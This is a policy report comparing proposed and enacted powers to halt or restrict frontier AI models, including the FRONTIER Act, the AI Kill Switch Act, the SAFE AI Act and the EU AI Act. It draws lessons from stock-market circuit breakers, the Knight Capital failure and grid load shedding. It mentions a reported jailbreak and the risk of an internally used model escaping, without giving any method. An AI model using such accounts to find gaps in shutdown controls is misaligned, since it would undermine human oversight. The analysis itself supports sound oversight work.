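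The bill covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest routine duties apply only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The emergency power has no financial threshold, so it would also cover a small company with one very large model.

A threshold set as a fixed number of operations does not change with cloud prices. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. The bill lets the new Under Secretary for AI Security raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass an amendment each time it wanted to cover smaller models.

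Section 8 would let the Secretary restrict a model only for particular people, purposes or channels of access, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. In June, this would have let the Secretary keep Fable 5's coding functions off until Anthropic had blocked the reported jailbreak. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

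An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them in the restricted activity. This last group could include a cloud company reselling the model. By default, the order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. It would probably not bind a rival that had independently copied the model by distillation, because the rival would not be acting together with the developer.

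The FRONTIER Act appears to have no counterpart to the capability duty. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes incident-response plans and independent verification, but no requirement that companies keep a working way to shut down or partially restrict a model. Commerce could issue an order aimed at one category of user and find that the company had no way to carry it out, as it did with foreign nationals. An evaluator might notice the gap beforehand, but the summary does not list it among the things evaluators must check.

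The fine for violating an emergency order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, half the maximum in Lieu's bill. But a person who wilfully violated an order, or directed someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably deter an executive more than the company's fine.

### Conflicts with other federal powers and with state law

Section 8 would also be the only power that any federal official, including the president, could use to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order made on that ground under another power. This exclusivity rule looks like a response to Lutnick's June letter, but a future Commerce Secretary might avoid it, because it applies only to an action based wholly or substantially on catastrophic risk. The letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. The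 government could say that it was controlling exports, and a court would then have to decide what had really motivated the order.

The same rule could block the powers in Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act if Congress passed both bills as written. The FRONTIER Act would prevent other laws from authorising such restrictions unless they expressly refer to section 8, which the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security could still argue that it was responding to a past incident rather than an imminent risk, though the two would be hard to separate in a continuing emergency. Adding one sentence to either bill would resolve the conflict.

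As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kinds of law the bill targets. The bill does not list shutdown duties or orders among these areas, and the rule that makes section 8 exclusive applies only to federal officials. California could therefore argue that it remained free to order a shutdown, though a developer would surely contest this.

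That freedom would be less useful than it sounds, because a state that could order a shutdown but could not require incident reports or independent tests would have trouble knowing when to use its power. The bill would let state attorneys general sign up to receive the federal reports, which would help, but the state would depend on what the federal system collects.

Trahan has since changed her position on state law. Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19 she published a summary of a revised version that would override state laws only if they are less protective than the federal rules. It found that no bill text had followed by the end of the month. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Lieu, who had earlier accepted that federal rules could displace state ones, now rejects any bill that would prevent states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

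### Drafts from the autumn of 2026

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government's decision could be challenged in federal court. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would override state AI laws. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

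Blocking a release is easier than stopping a model in use, because no hospital or business depends on an unreleased model. But it does nothing about dangers discovered after release. A law that only controlled releases would not have helped on June 12, when Fable 5 was already in use.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October and which has no standing in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make preventing the release of a dangerous model harder than it is under existing law. The draft fits poorly with Dario Amodei's June essay, in which he asked for a government power to block deployment.

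Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act on November 19. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections under the act. The three released a discussion draft of the full text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, but have not yet introduced a bill.

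*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE draft with the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, a new bill from Senator Adam Schiff. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even internal deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

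Under the SAFE draft, the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues see this delay as the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. During those 18 months, the Secretary could also halt a model without most of the testing system meant to show whether a halt is justified. Delaying the emergency power as well would leave the country with no express power to halt a model in the meantime, so starting the testing sooner is probably the better fix.

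### The power already in force in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties. This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

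The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with its request up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Daily fines of $20 million, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, would reach $600 million after 30 days and keep growing.

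The EU AI Act takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product law, and they fit a hosted model loosely. It defines them for AI systems but not separately for models. Withdrawal prevents further supply of a system. A recall gets the system back from those who already have it, takes it out of service or disables its use. For a hosted model, both would mostly mean cutting off access from the EU, which is easier for an operator than sorting users by nationality. A recall would reach few existing copies of an open-weight model.

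The AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to maintain a shutdown mechanism like the one in Lieu's bill. One of its explanatory recitals also excludes a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exception covers a research model used only by its own staff, although the risk of the model escaping may be just as great.

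An amendment proposed in the UK in May 2026 concerned the shutdown of both AI systems and data centres. Shutting down a data centre stops the machines that run a model, so it could work even if the model's operator refused to cooperate. It could also cut off every other customer whose software runs there.

### Status in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Status | Systems covered | Who decides | Available measures | Penalties |
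|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Rejected: vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | The developer, or a court at the Attorney General's request | Full shutdown of copies the developer controls | None, as the bill never took effect |
| California SB 53 | In force | Frontier models above 10^26 operations | No one has a shutdown power | Published frameworks and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
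| California's November 2026 report | Proposed: recommendations only | Dangerous AI models | The state | Containment protocols and immediate shutdown | None until the state legislates |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | In force, but their reach over remote use is disputed | Models named in a letter to the company | Commerce Department | Licence requirement for access by foreign persons | Civil and criminal |
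| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Proposed: in House committee | Systems above $100 million in computing cost, from companies earning at least $500 million from them and offering them to third parties | Secretary of Homeland Security | Suspending accounts, ending access, stopping inference, shutdown | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | Proposed: revision under way | Models above 10^26 operations, including internal ones | Secretary of Commerce | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |
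| SAFE AI Act | Proposed: discussion draft | Frontier models, with testing before internal or external deployment | Secretary of Commerce | Blocking a release; emergency halt | Civil penalties |
| Senate draft reported in September | Proposed: no published text | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Federal government, body not settled | Blocking a release | Not settled in public |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | General-purpose models on the EU market | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

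## How stock-market circuit breakers work and how they have performed

US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6 percent in one day. The next day, the markets nearly stopped without any planned halt. *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, reports that sell orders overwhelmed many individual stocks until trading in them halted. Several options and futures exchanges closed without coordinating, and rumours spread that clearing houses had failed. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance".

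### The market-wide rule

The current rule dates from 2012 and is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. If the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes. Each halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 pm onwards, so a late fall of less than 20 percent doesn't prevent a normal close at 4 pm. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day, at any time of day.

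The S&P 500 closed at about 2,741.38 on March 11, 2020. People's Pundit Daily (2020) listed the resulting levels for March 12 as 2,549.48 for the first halt, 2,385.00 for the second and 2,193.10 for closure, so a loss of about 192 points would halt trading. The index reached the first level at 9:35:44 am, and exchanges began to reopen at 9:50:44. Prices recovered a little and then fell again, but the index's low of about 2,479 was some 94 points above the second level, so trading continued for the rest of the day.

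Nobody has to approve the halt. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and several large trading firms, explains that a central data system computes the three trigger levels before the market opens. From 9:30 am the system receives a new index value every second. When the index crosses a level, the system alerts the exchanges, which halt trading in more than 9,000 securities.

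In March 2020, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) still relied on staff to halt trading in S&P 500 futures, which are contracts that fix a price for a later date. The staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute after the trigger. Over the four halts that month, traders bought and sold some 4,400 contracts during these delays.

### Price bands for single stocks

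A second rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like stocks). It sets a band around the average price of the past five minutes, usually 5 percent either way for large companies and 10 percent for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, they can trade only between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopens the stock with an auction.

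Because the band moves with the average, a stock can lose a third of its value in a day without a pause if it falls slowly enough. This rule depends on how fast the price moves, whereas the market-wide rule depends on the total fall since the previous close.

Small differences in a trigger can greatly change how often it pauses trading. The first single-stock rule, introduced in June 2010, paused a stock that moved 10 percent from its highest or lowest price of the past five minutes. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) counted 400 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange in almost three years under that rule, and 1,113 in the first fifteen months of the current rule, which exchanges phased in from April 2013. They attribute the increase to the current rule measuring moves from an average price, which lags behind a moving price, though the threshold also fell from 10 to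 5 percent.

### Who can stop trading, and for how long

Exchanges and the SEC can also stop trading at their discretion. An exchange can halt a stock while the company prepares an important announcement. It can also pause a stock whose quotes have moved outside the price band without meeting the conditions for an automatic pause, if it judges the pause necessary for orderly trading. The SEC's powers come from section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

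| Measure | Condition | Who acts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 pm | Automatic | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure | S&P 500 down 20 percent | Automatic | Rest of the day |
| Single-stock pause | Price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Automatic, through the listing exchange | Five minutes, with possible extension |
| Single-stock halt for news | The exchange's judgement | Listing exchange | Until the exchange lifts it |
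| Suspension of one security | Public interest and protection of investors | SEC | Up to 10 business days |
| Suspension of a whole exchange | Public interest and protection of investors | SEC, once the president has said he does not disapprove | Up to 90 days |

Automatic circuit breakers can halt trading across the whole market for 15 minutes, and even the most severe automatic halt ends before the next morning. Closing an exchange for weeks requires action by a federal commission and the president's assent.

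### October 1997: a trigger that had gone stale

The original 1988 rule set its thresholds in Dow points instead of percentages. A 250-point fall, then about 12 percent, would halt trading for one hour, and a 400-point fall, about 19 percent, would halt it for two. Share prices then rose for years, so by July 1996 a 250-point fall was only 4.5 percent.

The officials who proposed the rule had expected to review the numbers every quarter. The rule was also a pilot that needed renewal every year, so the exchanges and regulators had regular chances to correct it. They halved the length of the halts in 1996 but didn't change the point triggers until January 1997, when they raised them to 350 and 550. By October, stock prices had risen so much that a 350-point drop was a 4.5 percent decline, compared with 5.4 percent when the trigger was set.

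On October 27, 1997, worries about Asian economies drove the Dow down 350 points by 2:36 pm, and trading stopped until 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, which ended the session 30 minutes early. The next day prices fell further at first, but the Dow closed up 4.7 percent.

SEC staff interviewed the busiest firms and concluded that both triggers had been too low. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and trading had been orderly before the first halt. That halt was unnecessary but fairly harmless. Most firms waited, and more than 82 percent of the S&P 500 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) were trading again four minutes after it ended. The early close worried the staff more, because investors who expected it may have hurried to sell in the last 24 minutes of trading.

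In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point triggers with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

### Two falls that the market-wide rule missed

The new triggers were too high to stop trading in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. The Dow dropped about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 pm and rebounded within minutes, while some shares briefly traded for a cent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because the lowest trigger did not apply after 2:30 pm. The only safeguard that acted was an automatic system at CME, which paused the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds at about 2:45 after a rapid 5 percent drop.

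The exchanges responded with the present rule, which lowered the triggers, extended the hours in which the first two steps apply, shortened the halts and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 as the benchmark.

On August 24, 2015, the new rule did not halt trading during a fall of the size it was written for, because the index it relied on was out of date. An SEC research note, summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, found that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell as much as 7.8 percent that morning, while the index showed a fall of only 5.2 percent. At 9:35 am the NYSE had opened trading in just 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies it listed. For the others, the index still used the previous Friday's closing prices, so it never reached the 7 percent trigger. A halt might not have helped much, since the fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

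S&P Dow Jones Indices, the private company that calculates the index, later changed its method to use prices from all exchanges. The MWCB Working Group found in 2021 that the index still had no completely independent backup, and considered this a single point of failure.

The single-stock rule stopped trading 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds. Many products paused again soon after reopening. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) examined 462 funds with listed options and found that 90 had paused at least once, 50 of them more than four times. One fund paused 11 times. Of three large funds that tracked the S&P 500, only one strayed far from the price of index futures,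 and it paused twice.

ICI, the trade association of US investment funds, argued that the halts had worked but that exchanges had no common rules for reopening. Some exchanges used an auction with a limit on how far the price could move, while others did not. If a fund reopens at a poor price, its price can immediately return to the edge of its permitted band. Several exchanges have since adopted auctions that delay reopening and widen the permitted range when the price would fall outside it. In March 2020, funds with this protection were less likely to pause again within half an hour of a market-wide halt.

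### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can bring on a trading halt by prompting investors to sell before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose trading halts when the index is down 7 percent. The index is down 6 percent, and a fund plans to sell shares gradually over the afternoon. A halt could prevent the fund from selling when it needs to, so it sells now. Other funds do the same, while buyers wait to see whether prices will be lower after the halt. Together, they push the index towards the 7 percent threshold.

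*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker, so that any difference comes from the rule. Investors in the model trade to share risk, and some hold more shares than they could safely keep through a halt. These investors can normally sell as prices fall, but when a halt is near they have to reduce their holdings before it begins, and buyers will take the shares only at a lower price.

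In the model, prices become much more volatile as the market nears the trigger. An earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), found that the breaker's presence makes the market more likely to reach the trigger. In the final version, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading it prevents is useful risk-sharing and how much is irrational speculation.

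Trading in October 1997 partly supports the theory that investors race to sell as a halt approaches. The expected surge in volume did not occur before the first halt, and at 1:59 pm the Dow came within seven points of the trigger, then recovered by about 70 points. After the reopening, however, S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.10 percent a minute, ten times as fast as in the morning. Nearly all the firms interviewed thought the second trigger had drawn prices towards it. SEC staff declined to draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon, especially because reaching the second trigger would also have closed the market early.

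In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5 percent, and closing the market for the day when it fell 7 percent. The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the rule's first trading day, and again on January 7, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The securities regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

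*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility and speculation. The design left little room for recovery, because once the market reopened at minus 5 percent, a further fall of only two points would close it, whereas the first two thresholds in the US rule are six points apart. Individual investors also dominate Chinese trading, so the same thresholds might have worked somewhat better elsewhere.

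Circuit breakers can also interact with price limits on individual stocks. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied stocks that rose to a daily price ceiling during a market collapse. On one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices was six times as strong when the market index was within 3 percent of triggering its own circuit breaker. The sample was small, but the finding suggests that designers should test overlapping rules together.

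One proposed remedy for the magnet effect is to halt trading when volatility, rather than price, passes a set level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that this weakens the effect, though only in a theoretical model. A volatility trigger is also harder for the public to follow.

### Evidence on single-stock pauses

Single-stock pauses happen often enough to study statistically, but measuring their effect requires knowing what would have happened without them. Trading pauses when a stock's price is already moving sharply, so turbulence in the following half hour does not prove that the pause caused it.

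Hautsch and Horvath compared how volatility changed around trading pauses with how it changed around price moves from before the rule existed. They selected 195 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010 and June 2014 that had enough trading before and after them. They matched these with 1,755 price moves of more than 5 percent in five minutes, in the same stocks, between January 2009 and May 2010.

Volatility was higher in the 30 minutes before a pause than before a comparable move in the earlier period, which fits the magnet effect. After the pause it was about twice as high and stayed high for roughly half an hour. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, making trading more expensive. But the pauses had benefits. They tended to break a run of falling or rising prices, and traders used the five minutes to place orders that brought the price closer to a stable level. Some began trading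 against the price movement before the pause, apparently because they knew the rule would protect them from an extreme move.

*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) found instead that pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced volatility afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The study uses the fact that Tokyo sets its triggers in yen. The same trigger is a larger percentage move for some stocks than for others, depending on their price, so equally bad overnight news can pause one of two otherwise similar stocks but not the other. The data cover the 500 most valuable firms from January 2014 to March 2021 and include 77,528 pauses at the morning open.

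Tokyo's pauses also work differently from American ones. If new orders bring the price back within the permitted range, trading can start at once. Otherwise, the exchange widens the range every three minutes. On March 13, 2020, Toyota's shares would have opened at 5,850 yen based on early orders. The exchange delayed the opening and widened the range three times, and the shares began trading at 9:09 am at 5,926 yen. The median pause at the open lasted three minutes.

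Kasahara and Yamada argue that comparisons across periods are unreliable because trading technology and the mix of traders may have changed after 2010. Hautsch and Horvath checked for such changes and found no significant difference in average volatility, volume or spreads between their two periods, but they could not rule out changes they did not measure.

The two studies also measure different effects, so both could be right. Hautsch and Horvath's comparison includes the effect of the rule itself, which traders anticipate. Kasahara and Yamada compare stocks under a rule that everyone already expects, which isolates the effect of an actual pause. A rule could make traders more nervous before a pause and still calm them once it begins. The Tokyo result is less reassuring about emergencies, however, because the benefits were weaker for volatile stocks that had recently lost value, particularly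 when the whole market was falling.

### March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread. Each time, the S&P 500 fell far enough to trigger the 7 percent threshold but not the higher ones.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 am | Down 8.01 percent | Down 7.6 percent |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 am | Down 9.58 percent | Down 9.5 percent |
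| March 16 | 9:30:01 am | Down 12.18 percent | Down 12 percent |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 pm | Down 9.83 percent | Down 5.2 percent |

The mechanism worked well, helped by regular industry-wide tests. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group also concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Quoted prices became steadier after each reopening, until they were about as steady as on other turbulent days that spring. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, summarised by DerivSource, also found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased.

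Both studies came from bodies that run or represent exchanges. Neither had data on the same mornings without a halt, so they can't rule out that the market would have calmed down anyway. In an MIT Sloan article, Hui Chen asked whether it was necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock". A halt gives investors time to correct a panic, but much of the bad news in March 2020 was real.

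The Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, noting that prices kept falling after each halt and then settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. This is weak evidence, because the magnet effect concerns how prices behave before a halt, and three of the halts began within six minutes of the open, the one on March 16 after barely a second of trading. March 11 provides stronger evidence, since the index fell 6.07 percent and then turned back without a halt. On April 4, 2025, during a sell-off over new tariffs, the S&P 500 closed almost 6 percent down, again without a halt. Chen and colleagues claim only that the breaker makes a halt more likely, so a few near misses do not refute them either.

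In July 2021 the NYSE asked to make the 2012 rule permanent, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). The rule had operated as a pilot for nine years.

### Knight Capital and the duty to stop one's own orders

A market-wide halt is a poor remedy when one firm's software goes wrong. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, therefore requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must control these safeguards itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them.

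Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, was already subject to the rule when it lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old, unused program, which the new instructions accidentally switched on. That program kept sending orders because it no longer tracked when a customer's order had been filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

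Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to diagnose the fault with the system still running. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program there too and increased the losses. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no control that automatically restricted orders based on the firm's total exposure. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

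The American rule requires controls but does not expressly require a kill switch, while the EU rule does. Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in force since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. They must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that they can cancel the orders from one source without stopping the rest. Their compliance staff must at all times either have access to the switch or be able to reach someone who does.

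Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so an EU-style kill switch would have limited Knight Capital's losses only if someone had used it early, before anyone understood the cause.

### What markets suggest for AI

An AI law can copy the markets' practice of acting by published rule more easily than their numerical triggers. Even in markets, where prices are public and change by the second, the trigger was outdated in 1997 and the measurement failed in 2015. Renewing the rule every year had not kept the trigger current. The FRONTIER Act's fixed training threshold could also become outdated. A statute that relies on a number should name someone who must recalculate it on a fixed date.

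Markets can let a computer order a halt because the halt is short and ends by itself. A comparable first step for AI might be a brief throttle or a pause on new agent tasks, which would give officials time to examine the evidence. A named official would have to decide on any longer suspension. Lutnick's June letter skipped that first step and had no end date.

The false alarm in October 1997 did little harm, partly because investors still owned their shares during the halt. When an AI model is suspended, businesses whose software depends on it lose the service itself, and Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. Legislators can therefore tolerate fewer false alarms, unless the first measure is very short or affects few users. Knight's case is a reason to give companies a narrow switch that staff can use before they have found the fault.

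AI suspensions could also produce a magnet effect, though nobody appears to have measured one. Customers who expected a suspension might rush to finish large jobs, and an attacker might speed up an operation. A developer close to a published incident limit would have a reason to delay reporting the next incident. Keeping the trigger secret would reduce these incentives, but companies would then have to guess what it was, as Anthropic had to in June.

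## How power grids cut demand in an emergency

In an emergency, grid operators shed load, which means they cut power to some customers. They cannot pause the whole grid the way an exchange pauses trading, because a shutdown is the disaster they are trying to prevent. Load shedding comes only at the end of a longer sequence of emergency steps, and official inquiries have examined in detail several days when that sequence failed.

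### Why supply and demand have to match

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as users draw at every moment, because the wires store none and batteries hold only a small part of what a large grid needs. Most large power stations use heavy spinning machines that turn in step with one another. Their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 hertz in Europe. If users draw more power than the stations supply, the energy stored in the spinning machines makes up the difference, so the machines slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises.

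Engineers can estimate how fast the frequency will fall at first:

rate of fall = (normal frequency × missing power) ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

Suppose a 60-hertz grid has 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines and loses 2.5 gigawatts of generation. The frequency starts to fall by 0.5 hertz a second. If nothing responded, it would reach 59.3 hertz in 1.4 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to make a decision. Texas starts disconnecting customers automatically at that frequency.

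Low frequency can damage turbines, so power stations disconnect themselves to protect them. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, sets limits on this in *System Operations and Control Requirements* (2026), part of its operating rules. A conventional power station there must stay connected for at least nine minutes at 59.4 hertz, but only 30 seconds at 58.4 and two seconds at 58.0. At 57.5 hertz it may disconnect at once. Each station that disconnects worsens the shortage for the rest, which can lead to a blackout.

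Frequency is also nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a relay, an automatic switch, can detect a shortage hundreds of miles away without receiving a message.

### Reserves, paid cuts and public appeals

Generators respond first when the grid's frequency drops, using devices called governors to increase their turbines' output. Texas RE's *Primary Frequency Response in the ERCOT Region* does not require steam and hydro turbines with mechanical governors to respond to frequency deviations of up to 0.034 hertz.

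Operators also pay for reserves, some of which come from customers instead of power stations. In one Texas programme, large users agree to cut their demand by a set amount within ten minutes of an instruction, or to let a relay disconnect them when the frequency drops. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lets these users supply up to half of that reserve. ERCOT (2026) counts some of them alongside spinning generators when it calculates how much capacity could stop a sudden fall in frequency.

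Before the frequency moves, operators can tell how close they are to trouble by the size of the remaining reserve. Voice of Denton's *ERCOT Updates Emergency Reserve Requirements* reports that ERCOT issues a "Watch" when reserves fall below 3,000 megawatts. ERCOT's engineers studied how the grid behaved from January 2019 to June 2022 and concluded that they needed 1,500 megawatts of reserves to avoid the risk of automatic load shedding.

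If reserves keep shrinking, operators ask the public to use less electricity. On September 6, 2022, during a heatwave, California sent an emergency alert to millions of phones, and demand dropped by more than 1,000 megawatts within minutes. The state avoided rotating outages that evening. But these appeals are voluntary, so operators can't know beforehand how many people will respond.

### Emergency alerts and rotating outages

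North American grid operators share a scale of energy emergency alerts. The reliability coordinator, the control centre responsible for a region's grid security, declares the level and can skip levels if conditions worsen quickly.

| Alert | Condition | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | All available generation is in use or committed | Operators call on reserves and stop optional sales to neighbours |
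| Level 2 | The operator can no longer meet its expected needs | Public appeals, contracted cuts, slightly lower voltage |
| Level 3 | Cuts to firm load are imminent or under way | Rotating outages |

Firm load is demand from customers who have not agreed to interruptions. At level 3, the regional operator gives each local utility a share of the total cut, and the utility switches off one group of neighbourhood circuits for perhaps half an hour, then moves to the next.

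Rotation works only while there are spare circuits to rotate, so every exemption lengthens the outages for everyone else. Suppose a utility's customers draw 1,000 megawatts. The utility reserves 250 megawatts of circuits for the automatic relays and exempts another 350 because they serve hospitals and other critical users. That leaves 400 megawatts to rotate. If the operator orders a cut of 100 megawatts, each remaining circuit is off for a quarter of the time. If it orders 400, all of them stay off until the emergency ends.

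Manual and automatic shedding can also interfere with each other, because an automatic relay can't reduce demand by disconnecting a circuit that an engineer has already switched off. *Emergency Preparedness and Operations* (2021), a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires operators to plan manual cuts that overlap as little as possible with automatic ones.

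### Automatic load shedding

Relays disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far or too fast for people to respond in time. NERC requires these relay schemes to handle, in simulations, a supply shortage of up to 25 percent of demand, such as when users draw 60 gigawatts and power stations supply only 45.

ERCOT's August 2026 guide contains both the Texas steps in force at the time and a revision that will replace them once ERCOT has updated its systems, no earlier than October 1, 2026. The percentages in the table are running totals. The last column applies the revised percentages to Texas's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023 according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*.

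| Frequency | Minimum share disconnected, August 2026 | Minimum share after the revision | Revised share at record demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.3 hertz | 5 percent | 5 percent | 4.3 gigawatts |
| 59.1 hertz | 5 percent | 10 percent | 8.6 gigawatts |
| 58.9 hertz | 15 percent | 15 percent | 12.8 gigawatts |
| 58.7 hertz | 15 percent | 20 percent | 17.1 gigawatts |
| 58.5 hertz | 25 percent | 25 percent | 21.4 gigawatts |

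A relay must act within half a second. The revision also requires it to wait at least a tenth of a second, so that a brief disturbance in the measurement is less likely to cut people off needlessly.

A second set of relays deals with a frequency that stops falling but doesn't recover. If it stays at 59.5 hertz for 90 seconds, these relays disconnect 1.5 percent of demand, then another 1.5 percent after 120 seconds and again after 150. The August rules let utilities choose whether to install this second set, but the revision makes it compulsory.

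Utilities must spread the disconnected circuits across the state. They may later swap one group of customers for another to shorten each outage, but they can't reduce the total cut without ERCOT's approval. Every year, before the season of highest demand, ERCOT checks that each utility has enough circuits fitted with relays.

### Who may order a cut, and who must obey

Control room operators can order cuts without permission from a minister, a regulator or a court. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) authorises system operators to take action "up to and including shedding firm load" when the grid exceeds its safe operating limits.

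Utilities and power stations must follow an operator's instructions unless doing so would be physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. Under a NERC standard, a company that cannot carry out an instruction must tell its reliability coordinator, who can then try something else.

These duties come from section 215 of the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies an organisation, currently NERC, to write reliability standards, as FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains. Industry engineers write most of the technical detail, but a standard becomes law only if FERC, a public regulator, approves it. Either body can then enforce it, and violations can cost a company more than $1 million a day.

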